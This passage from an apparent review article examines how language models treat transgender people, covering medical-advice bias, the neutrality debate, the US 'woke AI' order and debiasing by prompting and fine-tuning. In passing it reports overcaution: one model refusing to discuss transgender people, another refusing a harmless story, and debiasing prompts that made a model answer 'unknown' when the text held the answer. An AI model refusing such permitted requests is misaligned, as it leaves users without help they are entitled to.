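Larger studies have counted how often models recommend a mental-health assessment. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, changing the patient's description but keeping the clinical facts the same. The models recommended these assessments too often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. Chang and colleagues describe the rate as six to seven times more than was clinically appropriate, while *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible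 AI in healthcare* describes it as six to seven times more than for other groups.

A model's recommendation rate for transgender patients can be compared with doctors' rate or with the model's own rate for other patients, but only the second comparison measures unequal treatment. Suppose doctors would recommend an assessment for 5% of patients, and a model recommends it for 30% of transgender patients and 20% of everyone else. The model's rate for transgender patients is six times the doctors' rate but only one and a half times its own rate for others.

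*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports a much smaller difference in 136,000 answers from ten models about patients with digestive problems. The odds that a model would recommend a mental-health assessment were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women as for the control group, and 1.44 times as high for Black transgender men. If the control rate were 20%, an odds ratio of 1.50 would raise it to about 27%. The odds ratios for low-income (1.49) and unemployed patients (1.48) were almost the same. In that study, the models seem to have treated being transgender much like other kinds of disadvantage, as a reason to suspect a psychological problem in a patient with digestive symptoms.

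## How chatbots answer questions about transgender people, and the dispute over neutrality

People also ask chatbots general questions about transgender people, such as what "nonbinary" means or whether a school's rule about toilets is normal. Two teams have put hundreds of such questions to chatbots, and both got better answers than they had expected. Most answers were supportive in the first test and accurate in the second. Both teams still object that chatbots often present the views of people who oppose transgender rights next to those of people who support them. Others defend this practice, and the US government thinks that chatbots are biased in the opposite direction.

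### Questions from Quora

Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025), in *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, gave ChatGPT and Meta's Llama questions about transgender people from the question-and-answer website Quora. They used 825 questions and ran the test in late 2023, according to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you*. Most of the questions leaned against transgender people, but most of the answers were supportive. About 12% were openly transphobic, or roughly 200 of 1,650 answers if each chatbot answered each question once.

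Michael Ann DeVito, one of the researchers, told the university that the chatbots handled simple questions well, such as how to use "they/them" pronouns. They did worse on complicated questions, especially medical ones, and some of their information was out of date. In one case, a chatbot claimed to be a 60-year-old Black woman and gave a transphobic answer that seemed unrelated to the question.

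DeVito says subtle problems were far more common than open hostility. Her example is an answer about gender-affirming care that describes the research and success rates, then adds that the reader has a right to disagree. She compares the chatbots to "poorly informed allies that really want to help but haven't done the reading".

Cisgender members of the team sometimes missed problems that transgender members noticed, and the transgender members didn't always agree with one another. The team used reflexive analysis, in which researchers draw on their own knowledge of a community to interpret a text instead of trying to set that knowledge aside. The transgender members may have recognised insinuations that their colleagues had never come across, or they may have counted more things as transphobic. A study could tell these explanations apart by recording everyone's labels before and after the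 team discussed them. Colleagues who had missed an insinuation would usually agree once it was explained, while colleagues who counted fewer things as transphobic would understand the explanation and still disagree.

The chatbots in this test are now three years old, and the 12% figure may be far too high for newer ones. But DeVito said after the study that newer chatbots still largely try to "both sides" every complex issue.

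PinkNews' *We asked seven AI tools to list ‘pros and cons’ of transphobia* (2025) describes a much smaller test, in which journalists asked seven chatbots for three advantages and three disadvantages of being transphobic. The first advantage GPT-4o listed was "cohesion with traditionalist groups". Because the journalists asked for three advantages, this mostly shows that GPT-4o follows instructions and is little evidence of how it would answer an open question.

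### 504 answers in 2026

QueerAF, a British publication for LGBTQIA+ readers, ran a larger test of newer chatbots. Its researcher Chloe Turner put 168 questions to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for 504 answers in total. The questions drew on a survey of readers and covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics. Parsons (2026), in *Revealed*, reports that 94% of the answers contained at least one legal or medical term, and concludes that chatbots present being transgender as a legal or medical issue.

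That conclusion asks too much of the measure, because a single term is enough to count. Suppose that an answer has 20 sentences, and that each sentence has a 15% chance of containing a legal or medical term. The probability that at least one of them does is

$$1-0.85^{20}\approx 0.96$$

On average, only three sentences in such an answer would mention law or medicine, yet 96% of the answers would count. If the answers had five sentences each, 56% would count, so a chatbot could get a much better score just by writing shorter answers.

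The choice of questions also raises the 94% figure. Healthcare and policy were two of the six themes, and both are hard to discuss without medical or legal words. Even the question that opens Parsons's article, "Why are some people transgender?", is about causes. All three chatbots answered that the causes are not fully understood and mentioned a mixture of factors, including biological ones, which Parsons treats as medical framing. A chatbot would probably also mention genes and development if asked why some people are left-handed, and few readers would think it had made left-handedness a medical issue. The 94% also needs a comparison, such as the figure for similar questions about deaf people or adoptive parents.

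A narrower version of the complaint is more convincing. QueerAF's *In the 'room of one' that AI chats create* (2026), an analysis by Kyle Taylor, points out that someone who only wants to know what "nonbinary" means might get a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex. Researchers can measure this problem by counting how many answers bring up law or medicine when the question has nothing to do with either.

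Taylor also reports, to his surprise, that the team rated four in five answers fully accurate and found nothing acutely harmful in two thirds of them. QueerAF had strongly suspected that the chatbots would give largely transphobic information, so these results are more credible than if they had confirmed that suspicion.

The team rated about a third of the answers as containing something acutely harmful, but only a fifth as less than fully accurate. So they must have judged at least 13% of all the answers, or about 67, to be both fully accurate and acutely harmful.

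One published example may be of this kind. Turner invented a mother, Maureen, whose child has just come out as transgender. The child's school allows only the toilets that match the sex recorded at birth, or a separate individual one. Maureen asked only whether this was normal. Gemini told her it was "completely normal" and suggested that she make sure the separate toilet was practical "rather than raising an objection to the rule itself". Gemini may well be right about British schools, but it also advised her to accept the rule.

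Taylor thinks such an answer can do more damage than a misleading newspaper article, because nobody else sees it or can object to it. That is a fair worry about any one conversation, but chatbots are in one way easier to check than newspapers, since anyone can put Maureen's question to Gemini a hundred times and publish the results.

### What transgender people asked for

Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, surveyed 120 transgender and nonbinary people in the United States and held workshops with 20 experts from the same community. They used the results to build a taxonomy of the ways a model's answers can harm this community, ranging from stereotypes to unsafe medical advice and lost access to housing or jobs. More than half of the harmful behaviours in the taxonomy concern how models portray people.

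Both of QueerAF's complaints are on the list, under political harms. Ungless and colleagues call one "bothsidesism", which means presenting transgender people's rights, or even their existence, as a debate. The other is medicalisation, which means reducing being transgender to a disorder and its treatment. One expert described a cycle in which medicalisation shapes what doctors think a transgender patient should be like, and patients who are still working out who they are then learn from those doctors. She feared that AI would amplify this cycle.

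A chatbot can also do harm by saying too little. When the researchers used a slur for transgender people in a question, one model replied, "I am not comfortable discussing transgender people." The reply didn't address the slur and made it sound as if transgender people were the taboo subject. Another model refused to write a story about two transgender women because it wasn't supposed to write anything "sexually suggestive". Correcting slurs can also be unhelpful. In one real conversation, a user who had been taking oestrogen for half a year said they didn't mind the same slur, but the chatbot kept reminding them that it was derogatory.

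Ungless and colleagues separate harms that are visible in a single answer, such as a slur, from harms that appear only across many answers. Bothsidesism can cause either kind. One answer that mentions the debate over toilets may be reasonable, but if a chatbot mentions a debate in nearly every answer about transgender people, and rarely does so for anyone else, its users will learn to think of transgender people as a controversy.

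The survey also asked what a chatbot should do with "polarizing topics" such as access to toilets. The most common answer was that it should present both sides but endorse the pro-transgender one. One respondent thought that AI should be neutral in most cases, but that the other side is so misinformed on this subject that AI should correct it. The most common answer may not have been the majority's view, and all the respondents lived in one country. Still, the people most affected most often chose an option that includes the opposing arguments.

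Ungless and colleagues tried out a small part of the taxonomy on five models, including ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet and two versions of Gemini. They made 972 requests for creative writing about people, covering 36 identities, and had Gemini Pro grade the responses. No model focused on transition in more than 20% of its responses for transgender identities, and only ChatGPT refused significantly more often for transgender identities than for others. They call the exercise a "toy example", and the results are rough, with an average of 27 requests per identity and human checks on only about 2% of the grades.

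### The case against presenting all sides

Scheuerman and colleagues recommend that developers move away from "value-neutral" answers that validate transphobia by taking an "all sides" approach. Their recommendation is easiest to defend on questions of fact, because listing a false claim as one of several perspectives misleads readers.

QueerAF's *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) reports that Turner asked Claude how much risk transgender women pose to cisgender women in public toilets. Claude answered that research and crime data show the physical risk to be "statistically negligible". It then called access to toilets one of the most contested debates in the United Kingdom and set out the arguments of Sex Matters and For Women Scotland, which want access to single-sex spaces to be based on biological sex, and of Stonewall and TransActual, which campaign for transgender people. Someone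 who skims that answer could conclude that the risk is a matter of opinion.

Turner had asked about risk, and Claude answered that question in its first sentence, then moved on to a different one. The first two groups do also argue from privacy and dignity, which crime statistics can't refute, but Turner hadn't asked about those arguments.

DeVito also argues that people who are already hostile to transgender people are unlikely to ask a chatbot about them, and unlikely to change their minds if they do. She thinks those who ask tend to be undecided, and that the impression of several respectable sides could push them either way. This is plausible, but most of the Quora questions leaned against transgender people, which fits poorly with that view.

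She also says that "the science is actually really settled", because people who have had gender-affirming procedures report extraordinarily high satisfaction. That goes further than her evidence, since high satisfaction among people who chose and had a procedure is little guide to when a 14-year-old should start hormones. The Cass Review, which the paediatrician Hilary Cass led for the National Health Service in England, reported in 2024 that the evidence for medical treatment of under-18s was weak, but GLAAD points out that every major medical association supports gender-affirming care. A chatbot that told a parent the whole subject was settled would be hiding a disagreement that the parent has a strong interest in knowing about.

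Developers would also have to decide which views count as prejudice. A claim that transgender people are dangerous is easy to classify because evidence can refute it, but proposed rules about sport or prisons are harder. One of Ungless and colleagues' respondents objected to chatbots that present anti-transgender views "as if they are reasonable just because they are not the most extreme". The respondent is right that a mild tone doesn't make a view reasonable, but someone still has to examine the argument to judge whether the view is prejudiced.

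Taking sides too eagerly might also backfire. One person whom Gaba and colleagues interviewed about ChatGPT's stories worried that readers who aren't transgender "might even adopt the narrative that trans people are overly sensitive". A chatbot that lectures people who ask clumsy questions could have the same effect, though Gaba and colleagues did not test this.

### The case for staying even-handed

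People who agree on the facts can still disagree on some questions, such as whether a transgender woman who went through male puberty should compete in women's weightlifting. Researchers can measure how much physical advantage she keeps, but reasonable people differ on how to weigh fairness to the other lifters against the harm of excluding her. A chatbot that pressed one answer on hundreds of millions of users would give its developer great influence over a decision that belongs to sports bodies and voters. Users who disagree would also lose trust in the chatbot, and might then stop believing what it says about toilets and crime.

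QueerAF relies on the same principle when it suits its case. About a fifth of the answers with legal or medical terms (roughly 95) used the Cass Review as a source, and QueerAF complains that only a handful mentioned that people dispute it. QueerAF calls the review "widely discredited", while the health service has built its policy on it. Whoever is right, a reader who hears about the review should also hear about the dispute. But here QueerAF is asking for more balance, while its main criticism is that chatbots balance too much. Its position is consistent if the space a view gets should reflect the evidence for it, but then that space depends on who assesses the evidence.

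Turner replies that the chatbots' "neutral middle" is "not neutral at all", because it reproduces the way clinics and courts talk about transgender people and leaves out what transgender people know about their own lives. In QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026), the anthropologist Mary L. Gray makes the related point that AI learns from whatever appears most often, so it more easily misses people who are rare in the data.

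If a chatbot aims for the average of published opinion, a campaign can move that average without adding any new knowledge about transgender people. Suppose that articles are rated from 0 (no restrictions on transgender people) to 10 (complete exclusion). Ten articles at 3 and ten at 7 average 5. If a campaign then produces 20 more articles at 9, the average rises to 7.

This is a good argument against averaging opinions, but it works less well against even-handedness, because a chatbot can be even-handed without looking for a midpoint. It can give each side's main argument, say which factual claims the evidence supports, and let the reader weigh them. It can also reserve this treatment for users who ask about the dispute. In the toilets example, Claude would have given only the figures on risk, leaving the arguments about privacy for someone who asks what the rule should be.

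Under the survey respondents' favourite option, the chatbot would also state which side it supports. Readers would then know the chatbot's position, but the developer would have to choose it, and conservative critics think developers have already chosen a side.

### The claim that chatbots already take a side

President Trump made that criticism official policy in the White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025). In it, he calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies and lists "transgenderism" among the concepts that bring DEI into AI. Mostly critics use that word, which makes being transgender sound like a doctrine. At the signing, he said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025).

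Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

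The order contains one example about gender identity, in which a model told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The conservative activist Christopher Rufo also mentioned misgendering when he praised the order, according to The Post Millennial's *Trump signs executive order banning government from using woke AI systems*. Even people who care a lot about misgendering can agree that the model's answer was absurd. The model had most likely learned a rule without learning how to weigh it against anything else. But one answer to an artificial question is poor evidence of how chatbots usually treat the subject.

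The Quora test offers critics better evidence. Most of the questions leaned against transgender people and most of the answers leaned towards them, so the chatbots weren't echoing their users. Scheuerman and colleagues were pleasantly surprised by this, but a critic could treat the same result as proof of bias. The totals can't show which reading is right, because a supportive answer might correct a false claim, show ordinary courtesy, or take a stand on a disputed policy, and only the last of these is partisan. Sorting the supportive answers into those kinds would at least let both sides argue about the same thing.

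Word choice is harder to settle, because some readers will see either "trans woman" or "biological male" as taking sides. A chatbot can avoid the choice by copying the user's words, but experts in Ungless and colleagues' workshops worried that an overly agreeable chatbot would repeat a hostile user's language.

The lean may also differ between parts of the same system. The pretrained models that Hafner and colleagues tested strongly tied gender to sex characteristics, which is closer to the critics' view. If finished chatbots lean the other way in open discussion, the likely reason is developers' later training, and critics are right to ask what it rewarded.

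The order has a similar difficulty with neutrality, because it lists "transgenderism" as part of a dogma but names no opposing belief about gender. Its supporters would reply that sex is a fact and the order only prevents developers from distorting facts. But many people who accept a transgender woman's description of herself don't deny what sex was recorded at her birth. They disagree with the order's supporters about which words and rules should follow from it, and a model that gets every fact about sex right still has to choose between "she" and "he" when referring to her.

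### From the order to contracts

The White House's guidance to agencies, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI" and doesn't mention transgender people. Vendors must supply their usage policy and documentation about the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests.

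The order also lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing ideological judgments, for example in a published system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot gets before each conversation). A company that openly tells its chatbot to use people's stated pronouns might therefore comply, though an agency could decide otherwise.

The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, has since drafted a contract clause containing the "unbiased AI principles". Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version in use since the autumn drops most of that wording (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual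 questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time.

The Pentagon has followed the order more closely. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a 20 October 2026 memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and provides template contract language.

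These rules apply only to what the government buys, and Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate private products. The rules may still affect everyone's chatbots. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) points out that the government is the technology industry's biggest customer, so companies now have to weigh decisions about content against the administration's wishes. A company could build a separate version for the government, but changing its existing one might be cheaper.

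Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy supports the aim of neutral models but doubts the guidance can achieve it. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires agencies to revise existing contracts only where practicable. She also thinks the administration applies its standard selectively. It kept expanding its use of xAI's Grok after her organisation and others reported that Grok had produced conspiracy theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points from Holocaust deniers.

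### Testing for even-handedness

The Office of Management and Budget gives paired prompts on political subjects as one example of a bias test. Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political even-handedness in late 2025. Anthropic's test compares a model's responses to matched requests from opposite political sides. OpenAI's uses neutral and politically slanted questions on the same subjects to check whether the slant changes the model's behavior. Both headline scores combine many political subjects, so a good score could hide uneven treatment of questions about gender.

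A researcher might send a model pairs of opposing requests, such as one for an essay in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's sport and one for an essay against. In a hypothetical test of 100 such pairs, the model refuses 2 of the requests for essays in favour and answers 10 others with a warning. It refuses 12 of the requests for essays against and answers 45 with a warning. That model clearly helps one side more than the other, and its developer would have to explain the difference or fix it.

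Equal treatment is the wrong goal when the facts favour one side. Given the prompts "Explain why transgender women are a danger in public toilets" and "Explain why they are not", a model that answered both with equal confidence would get a perfect score for equal treatment but misinform one of the two users. Paired prompts therefore suit requests for arguments and questions of value, while factual questions need a separate accuracy check.

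Graders can be partisan too. A grader who thinks "trans woman" is the neutral term will notice bias only in essays that avoid it. One remedy is to ask people who hold the view each essay defends whether they would be content to sign it.

None of this would detect when a chatbot raises a dispute that nobody asked about, which is what annoyed QueerAF. Detecting that requires asking questions that involve no dispute, such as what "nonbinary" means or how to congratulate a colleague who has just come out, and counting the answers that bring up a court case or a political argument anyway. The General Services Administration could use the same questions to look for "unsolicited ideological content". It and QueerAF would probably disagree about many answers on sport or hormones, but either would find much less to object to in a short definition of "nonbinary" than in one followed by a paragraph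 about the law.

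## What prompts, examples and explanations can change

Once a developer has decided how a chatbot should treat transgender people, the easiest way to get that behavior is to change the prompt and leave the model's weights (the numbers set during training) as they are.

A model predicts each word from all the text before it, so adding text can change the prediction, but only while the added text remains. An instruction such as "avoid stereotypes" makes the model favour the kind of text that usually follows such instructions. A definition can replace a meaning the model would otherwise infer, as with "neutral" in the TikTok test. Worked examples show which answers the developer wants and in what format. If the model explains its reasoning first, the explanation becomes part of the text from which it predicts the answer. A request to review an answer works in much the same way. Stating who is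 speaking supplies a fact the model lacked.

### Instructions about wording

Watson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, measured how readily nine models use "they" for a named person, and neutral nouns such as "congressperson". For each sentence, they compared the probabilities of the possible pronouns:

$$\text{share of "they"} = \frac{p(\text{they})}{p(\text{they})+p(\text{she})+p(\text{he})}$$

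They then put different statements in front of sentences such as "Hayden left ___ computer on", using the matching form of each pronoun. Their regression results give the approximate shares below, assuming the usual logit form.

| Statement before the sentence | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4% |
| The model is choosing a pronoun | 32% | 8% |
| The language should be gender inclusive | 75% | 7% |
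| Hayden uses they/them pronouns | 90% | 80% |

Only the last row has a correct answer, which is 100%, because the other prompts don't reveal Hayden's pronouns. Both models mostly followed the statement about Hayden, but only GPT-3.5 responded much to the general request for inclusive language. This may be because GPT-3.5 was trained to follow instructions and this version of Llama wasn't. Such training isn't always enough, though, since the same request had little effect on the pronouns used by three Flan-T5 models that were also trained to follow instructions.

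Watson and colleagues also asked for language that was "correct", "natural" or "grammatical". With these prompts, the share of "they" in most of the models was closer to the share under conservative prompts (such as one asking for traditional values) than under progressive ones (such as one asking the model to avoid misgendering anyone). The researchers call this a conservative bias. The comparison doesn't show that the word "correct" makes a model use "they" less, because a model unaffected by the word would also stay near its usual low share. But a developer who wants a chatbot to use "they" evidently has to ask for it.

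An overly broad instruction can also cause new errors. If a company told its chatbot to call everyone "they", the chatbot would stop assuming that nurses are women, but it would also use "they" for a transgender woman whose pronoun is "she". Kotek and colleagues note that using a neutral pronoun for someone who has asked for a gendered one can be misgendering. A better instruction would be to keep any pronouns in the text and add no gendered ones, though Kotek and colleagues didn't test any instructions of this kind.

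*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that instructions did not reliably correct even a simpler gender bias, models' tendency to favour men when generating media in local languages.

### Rewriting a text to show more respect

*Queer People are People First* (Dhingra, Jayashanker and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on sexual identity that used prompts to repair text a model had already written. The researchers removed the names and gendered words from about 200 Wikipedia biographies and had a GPT-3.5 model add two lines to each. Some prompts said that the person was a gay man, a lesbian woman, a straight man or a straight woman. A classifier then scored how much regard, or respect, the new lines showed. Compared with lines written without a label, regard was 0.31 lower for gay men and 0.27 lower for lesbians, but hardly different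 for straight people.

To find the words responsible, the team used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's score. They asked the model why those words might lower regard, then asked it to rephrase the text without them while keeping the meaning. The gap fell to 0.15 for gay men and 0.06 for lesbians. Asking the model only to raise the regard had already reduced the gaps to 0.21 and 0.16, so more than half of the improvement didn't require these steps.

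A higher score didn't always mean a better text. One original described an artist as openly gay when homosexuality was "heavily stigmatized and criminalized". The rewrite said he expressed his same-sex attraction "despite the societal norms of the time", which omits the risk of prosecution. This probably counts as erasure under Liu and colleagues' definition, because it plays down something the original stated.

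The scoring encouraged such changes. Dhingra and colleagues used the same classifier to select the words to replace and to grade the result, and they acknowledge that it sometimes associated "gay" itself with low regard. A similar method might turn "her employer sacked her for being transgender" into "she overcame a setback at work", which sounds more positive but hides what the employer did.

### Asking the model to explain or review its answer

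Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, tested two ways to reduce bias on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one question, a boy and a girl might react differently to a challenge, and the model must choose who is really emotional. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "not known".

In the first remedy, the model explained which answers relied on invalid assumptions before choosing one. In the second, it answered, then received an instruction to remove bias and answer again. The bias score for these questions is

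$$\text{bias} = (1-a)(2s-1)$$

where *a* is the share of questions answered correctly and *s* is the share of the remaining answers that follow the stereotype. On 2,812 questions about gender identity, GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.130 to 0.032 with explanations and to −0.014 with review. Using the published accuracy figures, *s* fell from about 69% to 60% with explanations and to 47% with review. The model therefore named a person less often, and when it did name one, it followed the stereotype less often.

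These results cover the whole gender category, including questions that compare men with women, so they don't show how well the remedies work for transgender people.

The remedies did much worse on questions whose text did contain the answer. The table shows the share of gender-identity questions answered correctly.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, answer missing | GPT-3.5, answer in the text | GPT-4o mini, answer in the text |
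|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 66% | 87% | 95% |
| Explain first | 84% | 47% | 78% |
| Review afterwards | 80% | 51% | 59% |

Explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 18 percentage points on questions with no answer in the text, but lowered it by about 40 points on questions the text did answer. They would increase its total number of correct answers only if at least 70% of the questions had no answer in the text. Most people who ask a chatbot about a document expect the answer to be in it.

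Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's new errors were "unknown" answers. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that caution may be preferable to bias when a model is uncertain. That is sensible when information is missing, but here the model had the information. If an article says that a councillor is nonbinary and a chatbot replies that the councillor's gender "can't be determined", the reply avoids a stereotype but ignores what the article says.

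Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, found an even larger trade-off across all of BBQ's subjects. They added a short phrase to the prompt to make Mistral 7B apply its stored knowledge of bias. Accuracy rose from 36% to 90% on questions where the text didn't contain the answer, but fell from 77% to 17% where it did. The bias score for the second group still improved because it excludes "unknown" answers, so a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the phrase had worked.

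One cause may be that models judge bias poorly. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether answers were biased, it labeled more than 90% of the unbiased ones as biased. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B are small, old models. GPT-4o mini lost fewer points with explanations, which suggests that newer models may handle this better, though it still lost 36 points when reviewing its answers.

### Which wording works best

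*Thinking Fair and Slow* (2024) compared three kinds of prompt. Telling a model why it should avoid bias worked best, followed by having it refine its own answer, and a plain instruction came last. Other studies suggest that no ranking holds for every model. Gallegos and colleagues found that review generally worked better with GPT-4o mini, and explanations with Llama 3. They also tried six plain instructions on GPT-4o mini, whose gender bias score started at 0.043. Two reduced the score to zero, while another left it at 0.030.

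Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, likewise found that no prompting remedy worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. Their gender tests covered only men and women. They also measured bias about occupations before and after turning sentences into multiple-choice questions, and found correlations of at least 0.94 between the two.

The high correlation shows that the occupations with the most bias before the change generally still had the most afterwards. It doesn't show whether the amount of bias changed. If a model's bias fell by half for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. In the largest Llama 3 model tested, the average bias fell by more than half, from 22 to 10 percentage points.

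Explanations can also increase a stereotype's influence. In Hirsch and colleagues' test of mental-health clinic appointments, explanations strengthened the preference for transgender patients. *Self-correcting for Debiasing Large Language Models* describes a similar problem, in which a bias that appears early in a model's reasoning spreads to later steps.

### Telling the model who is asking

Stating a person's identity can help when that identity affects the answer, but Gemini 1.5 Flash still gave advice about sperm to someone identified as a transgender man. Stating it can also lead a model to focus on something irrelevant.

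In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), Callihoo, Singh and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on ChatGPT 5.3 with 50 real questions about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and breakups. They asked each question as written, then with an opening statement that the writer was straight, and then with one that the writer was gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender. They ran every version three times and counted a behaviour if it appeared in at least one reply.

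ChatGPT mentioned the stated identity when answering 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and 2 of the 50 straight ones. The researchers judged the focus on identity unnecessary for nine of the LGBTQIA+ versions and none of the straight ones. One man asked why he could no longer laugh. In the version where he said he was gay, ChatGPT suggested that gay men often use humour as a "social shield", although nothing else in his question had to do with being gay.

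A version counted if just one of its three replies qualified, so the nine versions account for 9 to 27 of the 150 replies (6% to 18%). The results also don't separate transgender people from the others. Mentioning an identity isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who opens with "I am a lesbian" may well think it matters. The replies were similar on most other measures. ChatGPT never refused to answer, and its practical advice was usually much the same whatever the identity.

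When a woman who hadn't stated her sexuality asked ChatGPT whether the voices in her head would stop, it answered as if she had said she was bisexual. The researchers opened a new window each time, but they used the ordinary app with its default settings, so information from an earlier chat may have carried over. If so, a single mention of being transgender could affect later answers about unrelated problems.

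### The remedies compared

| Remedy and test | Improvement | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved examples and definitions (Leitner and colleagues) | Llama 3's accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.67 | Correct neutral labels fell from 65 to 45 of 88 |
| Stated author and worked examples (Dorn and colleagues) | Llama 2 flagged 15% of clear insiders' harmless texts, down from 47% with no author stated | Platforms rarely know who the author is |
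| Worked pronoun examples (Tang et al.) | DeepSeek-V3's score for "they" rose from 24.0% to 99.7% | The examples may only have fixed the answer format |
| Stated pronouns (Watson and colleagues) | The share of "they" rose from about 5% to 90% in GPT-3.5 | General requests for inclusive language barely affected some models |
| Reasons before a choice (Hirsch and colleagues) | Some models' gynaecology and prostate choices became more even | Little change for HIV and STI appointments |
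| Explaining assumptions (Gallegos and colleagues) | GPT-3.5's gender bias score fell from 0.130 to 0.032 | Accuracy fell from 87% to 47% when the text contained the answer |
| Rephrasing (Dhingra and colleagues) | The regard gap for gay men fell from 0.31 to 0.15 | At least one rewrite lost an important fact |

The rows use different models and measures, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Still, the largest gains with the fewest new errors came from prompts that supplied specific information, such as a person's pronouns or examples of the right answer. General requests to avoid bias did less well, partly because the model had to infer what counted as bias. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) warned in an earlier version of their paper that hand-written prompts might not work well against "exclusionary norms". The cisnormative default is one such norm. It often shows up in what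 a model leaves out, and a prompt about stereotypes may not help with those omissions.

### When a prompt is worth using

Prompting is cheap. Gallegos and colleagues estimated that running all 15,556 of their main questions through GPT-3.5 cost $2.56 without a remedy, $5.65 with review and $6.55 with explanations. A company can run the extra step and show users only the final answer. It can also change a prompt in minutes, so a forum for transgender people could give its moderation model the forum's own definition of a slur and revise it when members' usage changed.

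The same flexibility lets a developer push a model in the opposite direction. In Watson and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5's average share of "they" was 81 percentage points higher under prompts with progressive values than under prompts with conservative ones. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has a lot of control over how the model refers to people, and users often can't see the prompt. If the company adds no instructions, users have to write their own. A nonbinary user may then have to state their pronouns in every new chat, which most other users never have to do.

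Anyone who relies on a prompt should test it both on cases that need correction and on cases that don't. For a tool that summarises emails, that could mean 100 messages that state a colleague's pronouns and 100 that don't mention gender. A good prompt would preserve the pronouns in the first set and add no gendered ones in the second. If the developer tested only the second set, the instruction "never mention gender" would look perfect even if it removed every stated pronoun from the first. The developer would also have to repeat the test whenever the model changes, since the same wording can work well in one model and barely affect another.

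## What new data and fine-tuning can change

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so every user gets the change without having to ask for it. Researchers who try to remove bias against transgender people through training often measure the result with a test called WinoQueer.

### The WinoQueer test

*WinoQueer* (2023) began with a survey in which 295 LGBTQ+ adults described stereotypes that had harmed them. Of those who gave an age and a country, most were under 30 and most lived in the United States. The researchers turned the answers into 182 phrases, such as "are faking their identity", and combined them with names, identity words and sentence templates to make 45,540 pairs of sentences that differ only in the identity. One pair consists of the claim that no one likes transgender people because they are faking their identity, and the same claim about cisgender people.

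For each sentence, the researchers add up how well the model predicts the words that both versions share. For a model that reads from left to right, the sum is

$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid \text{all words before } u_i)$$

where the $u_i$ are the shared words. (The published formula also multiplies by 100, which doesn't affect any comparison.) The sum leaves out the identity word itself. Otherwise a rare word such as "cisgender" could lose simply for being rare.

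Suppose the sum is −31.2 for the sentence about transgender people and −32.0 for the one about cisgender people. The model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype when it is about transgender people, so the pair counts as stereotypical. The bias score is the percentage of stereotypical pairs, and a model with no preference would score 50. The 20 models in the study averaged 66.5, so they favoured the stereotype about queer people in about two pairs out of three. The average was 65.4 for transgender identities and 70.8 for nonbinary ones.

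A model that scores 50 can still have preferences, because the score doesn't measure the size of each difference and strong preferences in opposite directions cancel out. The 13 models in *WinoQueer-NL* averaged 50.5 overall, but 74.0 on pairs about transgender people, 79.0 on pairs about nonbinary people and 37.0 on pairs about gay people.

A model's published scores can also differ greatly between versions of the same study. GPT-2 preferred the stereotype in 99.98% of the transgender pairs in an earlier version of *WinoQueer* (2023), but in 56.4% in the later version.

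### Training on news and tweets

WinoQueer fine-tuned one copy of each of 16 models on about 119,000 American news articles on LGBTQ+ issues, and another copy on 4.3 million tweets. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and to 49.5 with the tweets.

The average of 49.5 is close to the ideal of 50 because eight models scored above 50 and eight below, with scores ranging from 36.7 to 70.3. The average distance from 50 is a better measure. It was 16.5 points before training, 9.2 after training on news and 7.5 after training on tweets, so training on tweets reduced it by a little more than half.

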